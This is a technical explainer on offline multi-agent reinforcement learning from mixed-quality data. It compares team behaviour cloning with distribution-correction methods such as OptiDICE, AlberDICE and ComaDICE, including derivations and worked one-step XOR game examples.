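# Offline multi-agent learning from mixed-quality data, and when behaviour cloning beats distribution correction

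## Training a team from a fixed record of behaviour

Offline multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a team of cooperating agents from a fixed record of past behaviour. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on those observations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by acting and adjusting to the numerical rewards it receives. In offline training, the learner can't try out actions. It has only a dataset of what an earlier team observed and did, and perhaps the rewards it earned. *Off-the-Grid MARL* (Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues, 2023) argues that offline training is useful because industrial systems can often log large amounts of data about their own operation, while simulators good enough to train in are hard to build. Its examples include train networks, ride-sharing fleets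 and electricity grids.

Logs of team behaviour seldom come from experts alone, so they usually mix good and poor behaviour. A team trained on the mixture is often worse than one trained only on the good part. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded actions. Much of the research in this field aims to develop methods that outperform behaviour cloning, but they do not always do so.

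### The decision process, and why agents act apart

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines as follows. There are $n$ agents and an environment with a state $s$ that the agents do not see directly. At each time step agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$. The choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which fixes the probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ of each next state $s'$ and a single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ that the whole team shares. The team's goal is the largest expected discounted return,

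$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a number just below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Since one observation may leave out a lot, an agent usually bases its choice on its history $h_i$ of past observations and actions.

A single controller could in principle read every observation and issue the joint action. Amato points out what that costs. The controller needs fast, free and perfect communication while the team is working, and the sets of observations and actions it must handle grow exponentially with the number of agents. The usual compromise is centralised training for decentralised execution. While training lasts, the algorithm may use anything on hand, including the true state and every agent's observations. Afterwards each agent has its own history and nothing else. The team's policy must therefore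 be factorised, meaning that it is a product of separate policies:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

When the joint policy is a product of individual policies, agents can all react to an event they all observe, but each agent randomises independently. The team therefore cannot coordinate its actions on a single coin flip unless every agent observes the result.

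Centralised training often involves a critic, a learned function that predicts future reward from a state (or history) and an action. A critic for the whole team needs a value for every joint action, and there are far too many joint actions to search. Value factorisation builds the team's critic from one function $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' values together, while QMIX combines them through a small network in which a higher value for one agent never lowers the total. With either method, the team finds the joint action with the highest total value when each agent picks the action with its own highest value, which each agent can still do alone after training. However, Amato notes that QMIX's factorisation should fail where one agent's right choice depends on what another does at the same step, as it does in many coordination problems.

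### Behaviour cloning for a team

Behaviour cloning treats the dataset as a pile of worked examples: given the recorded observation, predict the recorded action. For a team, the objective is to maximise the average log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded joint actions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, show what happens to this objective once the policy is factorised. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so with a dataset $D$

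$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,\mathbf{a})\sim D}\big[\log \pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s)\big] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_i)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big].$$

Each term on the right contains one agent's policy and that agent's recorded actions. Where agents see only part of the state, the agent's own history replaces $s$. Cloning a team of ten is therefore ten separate prediction problems, none of which involves rewards, a critic or teammates' policies. As a result, training takes little compute and is comparatively stable.

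The split also loses information about how the agents' choices went together, because each agent learns only how often its counterpart in the data chose each action. Two quite different joint policies can give every agent the same individual action frequencies, as Wang and colleagues point out, and factorised cloning would produce the same result for both. They address this by fitting an extra function, a copula, that describes only the dependence between agents. But using it requires sampling all the actions jointly, which agents that act separately cannot do.

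### Distribution shift and compounding error

A behaviour-cloned policy is trained on the states its demonstrators visited, but when it runs, its own actions affect which states it reaches. The difference between these two distributions of states is called distribution shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for physical systems such as robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to an observation that the demonstrations do not cover. A low error rate on the dataset therefore does not guarantee success at the task.

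*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this compounding of errors as an inability to get back on track after a mistake. Suppose, for example, that a clone errs on 1% of steps and earns one point per step until its first error, then nothing. On average, it loses about half a point over ten steps and about 37 points over a hundred, so a task ten times as long leads to a loss about seventy times as large.

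The textbook bound has the same form: with up to one unit of reward per step over $H$ steps, the shortfall can grow as $H^2$ times the average error rate. Researchers still disagree about how far this pessimism is justified. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the growth can be linear in $H$ when the demonstrator is deterministic, the clone uses the same policy at every step, and training uses the logarithmic objective above. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled is stable. Foster and colleagues' guarantee compares the clone with the demonstrator, who may perform poorly. This matters a great deal for mixed data, because even a clone that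 perfectly matches a mediocre demonstrator will be mediocre.

Copying errors do more damage in teams. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a bound of $n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ on how much reward any agent loses relative to the experts, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\epsilon$ is the cloning error of the worst-copied agent. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective task length, the bound still grows with the square of task length, and now also with the number of agents. For example, if each of ten agents independently matches its expert on 99% of steps, at least one agent deviates on almost one step in ten.

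Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) stress in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a small deviation by one agent can produce joint behaviour that appears nowhere in the data, even when every individual action looks plausible. They compared two ways of turning a critic into a policy. One strays slightly beyond the recorded actions, which can help a single agent but caused severe losses in their team experiments. A team training online would discover such a failure and correct it. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, identify the lack of this feedback as a central difficulty of learning coordination offline.

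A larger dataset can't easily fill the gaps either, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625. A million recorded steps, all taken in the same state, would cover at most about a tenth of those. Most joint actions are therefore out-of-distribution, and a method that needs their values has to estimate them without data.

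### Dataset labels and test environments

Researchers usually make their datasets by running teams trained online, and label each one by the quality of the team behind it.

| Label | Usual source of the data |
|---|---|
| Expert | A fully trained team |
| Good | A strong team, close to the best return anyone reaches in that environment |
| Medium | A partly trained team |
| Poor | A weak team, usually from early in training |
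| Random | Agents that choose actions at random |
| Replay | The experience a team stored while learning, from its first attempts onwards |
| Medium-expert | A medium and an expert dataset joined, usually in equal parts |

Formanek and colleagues grade their data as Good, Medium or Poor, and use "Replay" for a blend of all three. They set the boundaries between grades separately for each environment, so "Good" in one game need not match "Good" in another. The label still predicts a lot about how well behaviour cloning will work. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that cloning did well on expert data for two simulated walking robots and much worse on random data and some of the replay data.

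Four test environments recur in this research. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each unit in a small StarCraft II battle is a separate agent with a local view. The first version is so predictable that agents can do well by memorising which move to make at each time step, so a second version, SMACv2, adds randomness. Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, whose actions are continuous. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots fetch and deliver goods. Each robot sees only the three-by-three square around itself, and some aisles are too narrow for two robots to pass. Google Research Football has short scenarios that range from two or three attackers near the goal to a corner kick with ten learning agents.

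### With and without recorded rewards

Some datasets record the team's reward at each step. These rewards give the learner evidence, possibly noisy, about which behaviour was worth copying, so it can in principle combine good pieces of different episodes into a policy better than any in the data. Other datasets contain only demonstrations, meaning observations and actions. Learning from these is called offline imitation learning, and mixed quality is harder to handle there because the learner has to work out who was competent. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) studies this case for teams. Its data mixes expert and poor episodes without labels, and its first step is to sort them with help from a language model. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats each demonstrator's behaviour as a blend of optimal and suboptimal, and defines expertise as the probability of choosing actions that fit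 an optimal policy. The learner has to estimate both the expertise and the policy because it observes neither. Plain behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards, so the algorithm is the same for both kinds of dataset.

### Bad data and rival conventions

"Mixed data" can mean two different things, and they call for different cures.

A fixed record may mix good and bad behaviour. For example, half the recorded steps might come from an expert team of ten agents and half from a poor team that acts differently, with nothing in the observations to show which team is playing. In the data, all ten agents make the expert choice together half the time. Ten independent clones would each make the expert choice half the time, so all ten would make it together on only one step in 1,024. For a single agent, cloning such data would reproduce the average quality of the sources, but for the team it mostly produces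 combinations of actions that neither source ever played. Whether these combinations are harmless or disastrous depends on the game.

A dataset can also mix several good conventions, as when some teams pass on the left and others on the right. For *AlberDICE*, Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues (2023) built two such datasets from a version of the game Bridge, in which two agents meet on a narrow bridge and one must back off to let the other cross. The "optimal" dataset has 500 episodes of flawless play, with the first agent going ahead in some and the second in others. The "mix" dataset adds 500 episodes of random play. Discarding the random episodes leaves the optimal dataset, which is still hard to clone because if two clones each pick a direction by an independent coin flip, half the time their choices fit neither convention. The XOR game, a one-step game with two actions per agent, isolates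 the same problem. Filtering such data by reward does not help either, because both conventions earn the maximum reward.

Real benchmarks can contain both mixtures without this being obvious. Formanek and colleagues generated each of their datasets with three independently trained teams to keep the data from being too narrow. These teams may have settled on different conventions, so even a "Good" dataset may be hard to clone.

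### The alternatives to imitation

Two families of methods try to do better than copying. One is distribution correction, or DICE (from "distribution correction estimation"), which uses a policy's stationary distribution, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and joint action. For every recorded sample, a DICE method estimates the ratio of its frequency under a better policy to its frequency in the data. The method finds these ratios, called correction weights, by solving an optimisation problem that uses only recorded samples. In the simplest team version, each agent then separately learns to imitate the data by weighted behaviour cloning, in which a sample with weight 2 counts twice as much as one with weight 1. AlberDICE instead optimises each agent in turn against its teammates' current policies.

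Conservative methods train a critic and try to limit the harm from its errors. A critic trained on a fixed dataset will overestimate the value of some actions that are not in the data, and a policy that seeks high values will choose those actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the choice to actions likely under the data, and implicit constraint Q-learning (ICQ) computes its training targets from recorded actions only. Amato describes a complication specific to teams, in which conservatism can give the critic's value function many local maxima, so that an agent moving towards higher values stops at a poor one. This problem motivated OMAR, which adds a random search over actions to escape poor maxima.

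Both families take far more effort than cloning, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes cloning the first baseline for any offline study. It suggests that if an elaborate method cannot beat cloning, the data may hold too little information for improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates. On a single dataset, cloning can beat one such method and lose to another. Formanek and colleagues found that on the Good data for Pursuit, a cooperative game with image observations, cloning scored 78, a version of QMIX with CQL 54, and a multi-agent version of ICQ 93. The question is which properties of the data, the game and the method let a corrected or conservative team outperform one that copied the same record.

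## How distribution correction reweights the data

Correction weights compare the data with a better policy, which the learner doesn't yet have and can't run. The method therefore searches over visit frequencies first, then recovers a policy from them. The team versions of the method adapt a single-agent derivation from *OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021).

### A linear programme over visit frequencies

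The stationary distribution of a policy $\pi$ is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots\big],$$

where $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. For a team, $a$ is the joint action. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and summing gives the policy's expected discounted return, scaled by the same factor. The return is therefore linear in the frequencies. It isn't linear in the policy, since a different action in one state changes how often the agent reaches every later state.

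Only some sets of frequencies are achievable. An agent has to arrive in a state as often as it acts there, which gives one equation per state, the Bellman flow constraint:

$$\sum_{a} d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a} T(\bar s,\bar a,s)\,d(\bar s,\bar a).$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The left side is the total frequency of state $s$, and the right side adds up the arrivals from the start of an episode or from an earlier step. Suppose the only rewarding state lies three steps from the start and $\gamma=0.9$. No policy can give that state a frequency above $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, so the constraint rules out any solution that puts all the frequency there. The objective and constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear programme. Its solution gives a policy directly, because $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the share of the state's frequency that falls on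 action $a$.

An offline learner can't solve this programme as it stands. It doesn't know the transition probabilities $T$, and nothing keeps the solution near the data. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the data's own distribution $d^D$:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\Big[R(s,a)\,d(s,a)\;-\;\alpha\,d^D(s,a)\,f\big(w(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

subject to the flow constraint. Here $w(s,a)=d(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ is the correction weight. The function $f$ is convex and determines how the penalty grows, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Choosing $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The penalty covers states as well as actions, so it also discourages a policy that takes familiar actions but drifts into unfamiliar places.

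### From the constraint to a weight

The next step removes the constraint by the method of Lagrange multipliers. Each state gets a multiplier $\nu(s)$, a price on violating its flow equation. Rearranging the terms gives

$$L(w,\nu) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(s,a)\,e_\nu(s,a) - \alpha f(w(s,a))\big],$$

$$e_\nu(s,a) = R(s,a) - \nu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\nu(s').$$

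The learner maximises this over $w$ and minimises it over $\nu$. Both averages are over data in the dataset, namely starting states and recorded steps. The learner uses the recorded next states in place of the unknown transition probabilities. This step therefore never needs a value for an unrecorded action, whereas an ordinary critic often does.

The multiplier $\nu(s)$ behaves like an estimate of the reward still to come from state $s$, and $e_\nu$ behaves like an advantage, the amount by which a step beats that estimate. If a step with no reward leads from a state worth 5 to a state worth 10, then with $\gamma=0.9$ its advantage is $0+9-5=4$. Distribution correction can therefore give a large weight to a step that a filter on immediate reward would discard.

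For a fixed $\nu$, each weight appears only in its own term, so setting the derivative to zero solves for it. With $g$ standing for the inverse of the derivative $f'$, the solution is

$$w^*(s,a)=\max\{0,\ g(e_\nu(s,a)/\alpha)\},\qquad\text{which for KL is}\qquad w^*(s,a)=\exp\!\left(\frac{e_\nu(s,a)}{\alpha}-1\right).$$

The $-1$ multiplies every weight by the same constant, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. Putting the KL formula back into $L$ leaves a single minimisation over $\nu$:

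$$\min_\nu\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}[\nu(s)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{e_\nu(s,a)}{\alpha}-1\right)\right].$$

This problem is convex in the values $\nu(s)$, so a solver can find the global optimum when there are finitely many states and each has its own value. Representing $\nu$ with a neural network removes that guarantee, because the problem isn't convex in the network's parameters.

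The last step turns the weights into a policy. Weighted behaviour cloning does it by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w^*(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

which is the ordinary cloning objective when every weight equals 1.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with 50 episodes from a four-room maze, recorded using an even blend of the optimal policy and a random one. Multiplying the data's frequencies by the computed weights gave a near-optimal route to the goal. The maze is small enough that its transitions can be estimated by counting, so the example shows how the method works when the advantages are accurate.

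### What the penalty strength controls

As $\alpha$ grows, $e_\nu/\alpha$ varies less between samples, so the weights even out and the method approaches plain behaviour cloning. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the problem approaches the original linear programme, and nearly all the weight goes to the samples with the highest estimated advantage.

If 10 of 1,000 recorded samples have advantage 1 and the other 990 have advantage 0, then under the KL penalty each good sample gets $\exp(1/\alpha)$ times the weight of a poor one. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is a sample's weight, measures how many equally weighted samples would carry as much information as the weighted data.

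| $\alpha$ | Share of total weight on the 10 good samples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain cloning) | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 973 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 737 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 28 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 10 |

At $\alpha=1$ the correction barely reweights the data. At $\alpha=0.1$ it filters the data as intended, but the policy then learns from only about ten samples. The useful range is narrow, and its position depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\alpha$. A value of $\alpha$ that works in one environment is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another.

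Small values of $\alpha$ also magnify errors in the estimated advantages. Overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the sample's weight by $\exp(0.5)\approx1.6$ at $\alpha=1$, and by $\exp(5)\approx148$ at $\alpha=0.1$. If the learner overestimates one of the ten good samples by 0.5 at $\alpha=0.1$, that sample receives about 94% of all the weight. If it overestimates a poor sample by 1, that sample counts as much as an expert one.

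Chance can cause the same problem. The advantage contains an average over next states, but the dataset usually holds only one next state for each step. Suppose a step has a true advantage of 0 but is equally likely to turn out 1 better or 1 worse than expected. At $\alpha=0.1$ the correct relative weight is $\exp(0)=1$, but the average of $\exp(10)$ and $\exp(-10)$ is about 11,000. Actions that were merely lucky can therefore get far too much weight. Lee and colleagues prove that the single-sample objective is never below the true one and that the two are equal when the environment is deterministic.

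The $\chi^2$ divergence, $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, softens the effect because its weight, $\max(0,\,1+e_\nu/\alpha)$, grows linearly with $e_\nu$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the ten good samples get only about a tenth of the weight, and an error of 0.5 in a poor sample multiplies its weight by 6. But samples with a sufficiently negative advantage get a weight of exactly zero and stop contributing to training. OptiDICE uses a softened version for continuous problems, and ComaDICE, a method for teams of agents, uses one whose weight is exponential for negative advantages and linear for positive ones.

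### Trouble in the last step

Lee and colleagues report that weighted cloning works poorly in practice. If the better policy differs a lot from the data, few recorded samples carry any weight, and the learned policy gets almost no training in the remaining states. They replace it with a procedure that trains the policy on every recorded state, favouring actions with a high $\log w$ and penalising departures from the data's policy. The drawback is that this requires both a network that predicts advantages for actions the policy proposes, including unrecorded ones, and a model of the data's policy, which OptiDICE gets by behaviour cloning.

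Later methods changed how $\nu$ is trained, which also changed what the weights mean. They fit a separate function $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus the discounted next value, then hold it fixed while updating $\nu$. This "semi-gradient" training is more stable and avoids the bias towards lucky outcomes. However, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it breaks the flow constraint. In the form they analyse, the weights become the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_D$ is the data's policy. That ratio compares actions within a state but does not reflect whether a good policy would ever reach that state. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same result and argue that it hurts most when poor data dominates, because the clone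 still learns from states that only poor behaviour visits. Kim and colleagues also see a benefit, because every recorded state keeps at least one action with positive weight and so the policy learns something in each of them.

### OptiDICE extended naively to a team

The most direct team version treats the joint action as the action of one large agent. Matsunaga and colleagues set it out as a baseline for AlberDICE. The learner trains one function $\nu(s)$ on the state of the whole team, computes a weight for each recorded joint action, and then lets every agent clone its own recorded actions using those shared weights:

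$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,\mathbf{a},s')\sim d^D}\big[\hat w(s,\mathbf{a},s')\,\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big]\quad\text{for each agent } i.$$

Since $\nu$ depends only on the state, its input doesn't grow with the number of joint actions. Learning a function of the joint action would bring back the exponential growth. This version avoids that by computing each weight directly from the recorded reward and next state, which leaves it fully exposed to the luck problem.

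The weights describe joint behaviour, but each agent learns separately, which makes $\alpha$ harder to choose. For example, the 1,000 samples above could all come from one state, with ten showing the joint action of an expert team of ten agents and the rest showing every agent doing something else. At $\alpha=0.2$ the expert samples hold 60% of the weight, so a single controller would copy the expert joint action 60% of the time. Ten separate clones would each choose their expert action 60% of the time, but all ten would do so together on only 0.6% of steps. At $\alpha=0.1$ all ten would do so together on about 96% of steps. A team therefore needs far sharper weights than a single agent on the same data, and sharp weights leave few effective samples and large errors.

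No value of $\alpha$ selects one of several rival conventions, because equally good joint actions get equal weights. Matsunaga and colleagues show this in the XOR game, where the weighting removes the bad joint action from the data but the independent policies still produce it.

### AlberDICE: one agent at a time

AlberDICE avoids the mixing by never optimising over all agents at once. It holds the teammates' current policies $\pi_{-i}$ fixed, finds the best response of agent $i$, and moves on to the next agent. From agent $i$'s point of view the teammates become part of the environment, and the problem is an ordinary single-agent one with unknowns $d_i(s,a_i)$. The KL penalty still compares the *joint* distribution, $d_i(s,a_i)\,\pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)$, with the joint distribution in the data. That choice adds a term to the advantage:

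$$\hat e_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi^D_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s,a_i)} + \gamma\nu_i(s') - \nu_i(s).$$

The denominator is the probability that the recorded teammates chose $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ when agent $i$ chose $a_i$. If a teammate now takes some action 90% of the time, but took it in only 1% of the recorded cases where agent $i$ chose $a_i$, the advantage of $a_i$ falls by $\alpha\log 90$, or about $4.5\alpha$. On the narrow bridge, the correction therefore penalises an agent for going first when its teammate has settled on going first, because the two agents never both go first in the flawless episodes.

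The data still comes from the old teammates, so AlberDICE has to correct for the new ones. It gives each recorded step the importance ratio

$$\rho_i = \frac{\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)}{\pi^D_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s,a_i)}.$$

Products of this kind vary widely. If each of nine teammates is now 1.5 times as likely to take its recorded action as it was in the data, the ratio is about 38. If each is half as likely, the ratio is 1/512. Multiplying the training loss by such numbers would make it very noisy, so AlberDICE uses importance resampling instead, drawing its training batches with probability proportional to $\rho_i$. Resampling can only reuse recorded steps, so when the current teammates act very differently from the recorded ones, the same few steps fill the batch.

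To compute the ratio, AlberDICE first trains a model of the teammates' recorded behaviour. The model predicts one teammate's action at a time, given the state, agent $i$'s action and the teammates' actions it has already predicted. It can therefore represent correlations between the recorded actions without listing every combination, and its input grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Two further additions keep training stable. The exponential in the KL objective often made gradients explode, so Matsunaga and colleagues minimise the logarithm of the average exponential instead. They show that this changes the optimal $\nu_i$ only by a constant, adapting a proof for DemoDICE, a single-agent method for imperfect demonstrations. They also train a network $e_i(s,a_i)$ to predict advantages, because they extract policies as OptiDICE does and need values for unrecorded actions. They add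 a penalty from Conservative Q-learning to this network, so AlberDICE borrows from the conservative methods when it evaluates actions outside the data.

AlberDICE is guaranteed to converge to a Nash policy when the problem is small enough to list every state and the agents take turns solving their linear programmes exactly. At a Nash policy, no agent can improve the objective by changing its own policy alone. The process converges because the joint penalty gives all agents the same penalised objective, which has an upper limit and which no turn can lower. The result is a Nash policy for this penalised objective, which may differ from one for the original rewards. The proof doesn't directly cover the practical algorithm, which takes a single gradient step per turn instead of solving each programme.

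A Nash policy can also be far from the best one. Suppose, ignoring the penalty, that two agents earn 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both start with B, either agent would lose by switching alone, so alternating best responses leave them there. Matsunaga and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the starting point. They argue that more starting points tend to lead to good equilibria than to bad ones, but this is not part of the theorem.

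### ComaDICE: a factorised value and a shared weight

Bui, Nguyen and Mai (2024), in *ComaDICE*, return to the joint objective and change how the learner represents its value function. Each agent has a local value $\nu_i(o_i)$ and a local function $q_i(o_i,a_i)$. A mixing network $\mathcal{M}_\theta$, similar in purpose to the one in QMIX, combines them into team quantities:

$$\nu^{\text{tot}}=\mathcal{M}_\theta[\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n],\qquad A^{\text{tot}}=\mathcal{M}_\theta[q_1-\nu_1,\dots,q_n-\nu_n].$$

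The team advantage $A^{\text{tot}}$ then replaces $e_\nu$ in the weight formula. Bui and colleagues prove that the training objective is convex in the local values if the mixing network has non-negative weights and convex, non-decreasing activation functions. This generalises the convexity of OptiDICE to mixing networks of any depth, but only when the mixing weights and the functions $q_i$ are fixed. Training adjusts these together with the local values, and the combined problem is not convex in general.

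In practice, ComaDICE uses a single mixing layer, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the state. Bui and colleagues found it more stable than two layers, contrary to experience with online training, and suggest that two layers may overfit. But in a weighted sum, each agent's action adds the same amount whatever its teammates do, so it can't represent an action that is good only in combination with a teammate's.

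Every agent then clones its own actions using the team's weight for the step:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,\mathbf{a})\sim D}\big[w^{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a})\,\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\big].$$

One could compute a separate weight from each agent's local value, but Bui and colleagues point out that such weights would not be ratios of any local stationary distribution. They prove that the separately trained policies, multiplied together, are the best factorised solution to the whole team's weighted cloning problem, because the logarithm of a product splits into a sum. The proof doesn't show that this solution performs well. ComaDICE ends with the same step as the naive version of OptiDICE, so its agents can still make mismatched choices when two conventions are equally weighted.

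ComaDICE also fits its functions $q_i$ separately from the values $\nu_i$. This protects it from the bias towards lucky outcomes, but Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests that its weights need not satisfy the flow constraint either. Bui and colleagues tried values of the penalty weight $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100. They generally got their best results around 10 and poor results with the smallest values. In an appendix, they attribute the latter to too much imitation. However, a low $\alpha$ weakens the objective's pull towards the data, which should reduce imitation.

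### What each version has to estimate

Behaviour cloning fits one policy per agent from observations and actions. All three team versions of distribution correction also need recorded rewards, next states and starting states, and they require a choice of $\alpha$ and of the divergence. AlberDICE trains the most networks. If every agent has separate networks, a team of ten needs fifty, compared with ten for cloning. The following quantities are in addition to the agents' own policies.

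| Version | What it estimates that behaviour cloning does not |
|---|---|
| OptiDICE, extended naively | A value $\nu(s)$ for the team; a joint correction weight for each recorded step |
| AlberDICE | For each agent: a value $\nu_i(s)$; an advantage $e_i(s,a_i)$, including for unrecorded actions; a model of its own recorded behaviour; a model of its teammates' recorded actions given its own; importance ratios that change whenever the teammates do; correction weights against the current teammates |
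| ComaDICE | For each agent: a value $\nu_i(o_i)$ and a function $q_i(o_i,a_i)$. For the team: mixing weights that depend on the state; a joint correction weight for each recorded step |

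## Small games whose outcome can be calculated

A team trained with distribution correction may do badly because its estimates are wrong or because the method itself is unsuited to teams. In a one-step game, the agents act once, collect a reward and stop, so with two agents and a few actions we can calculate each method's result by hand. This removes estimation error and shows whether the method itself is unsuitable. There is only one state, so the flow constraint only requires the frequencies to add up to 1. Under the KL penalty, the correction weight of a joint action with reward $R$ is proportional to $\exp(R/\alpha)$.

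### Penalty XOR

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) based their analysis in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* on the XOR game. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Matsunaga and colleagues used a version called Penalty XOR, in which AA still earns 0 but BB earns −2.

Suppose the dataset contains only expert play, half AB and half BA. Its average reward is 1. Each agent chose A half the time, so two separate clones that sample from their learned policies produce all four joint actions equally often. Their expected reward is

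$$\tfrac14(0+1+1-2)=0.$$

Now add poor data, so that AA, AB and BA each make up a third of the dataset. The average recorded reward falls to 2/3. But each agent now chooses A two-thirds of the time, and the clones' expected reward is

$$\tfrac49(0)+\tfrac29(1)+\tfrac29(1)+\tfrac19(-2)=\tfrac29.$$

The worse dataset produces the better team because its extra A's make the penalised BB rarer. A perfect correction method would give AA a weight of zero, leaving AB and BA in equal parts. Cloning each agent separately on the remaining data scores 0 again, so correction does worse than plain imitation even though its weights are right.

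Partial correction doesn't help either. If each AB or BA sample counts $w$ times as much as an AA sample, the clones' expected reward is

$$\frac{2w}{(1+2w)^2}.$$

Plain cloning has $w=1$. Under the KL penalty, $w=\exp(1/\alpha)$, so the policy earns 0.13 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.06 at $\alpha=0.5$, and its reward approaches 0 as $\alpha$ shrinks. The best choice is $w=1/2$, which halves the weight of the good samples and earns 1/4. No correction method would choose it, because it favours the samples with the lower reward.

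This ordering depends on the payoff for BB, which a learner can't determine from the three-action dataset because BB never appears in it. In the original XOR game, where BB earns 0, perfect correction followed by cloning earns 1/2 and plain cloning earns 4/9. The two methods earn the same when BB earns −0.4, and plain cloning earns more when BB earns less than that.

Fu and colleagues prove a related limit for agents that share one policy. If both choose A with probability $p$, they earn $2p(1-p)$ in the original game, which is never more than 1/2. The separate clones above have the same limit, because a dataset with as many AB as BA samples gives both agents identical action frequencies. Agents can earn more if their policies differ. Fu and colleagues show that two agents with separate policies, trained online by following the gradient of the reward, can reach one of the two optima. A policy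 in which the second agent sees the first one's choice can play both optima at random, but the agents must communicate while acting.

### Checking the calculation against trained agents

Matsunaga and colleagues trained several methods on four Penalty XOR datasets, each an equal mix of the joint actions listed in the table below. Liu, Lin and colleagues later measured the rewards on three of these datasets in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024). In the table, "corrected" means completely removing every joint action except AB and BA, then cloning each agent separately.

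| Dataset | Average reward in the data | Cloning, calculated | Cloning, measured by Liu and colleagues | Corrected, calculated | ICQ's final choice | AlberDICE's final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | not tested | 1 | AB (earns 1) | AB (earns 1) |
| AB, BA | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | AA (earns 0) | AB or BA (earns 1) |
| AA, AB, BA | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0 | BB (earns −2) | AB or BA (earns 1) |
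| AA, AB, BA, BB | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | AA (earns 0) | AB or BA (earns 1) |

The measured rewards for behaviour cloning match the calculated ones. Matsunaga and colleagues also found that, as calculated, the naive team version of OptiDICE ended with both agents choosing A and B equally often on the three-action dataset. AlberDICE avoids this by optimising the agents in turn, so once one agent leans towards A, the other's best response is B.

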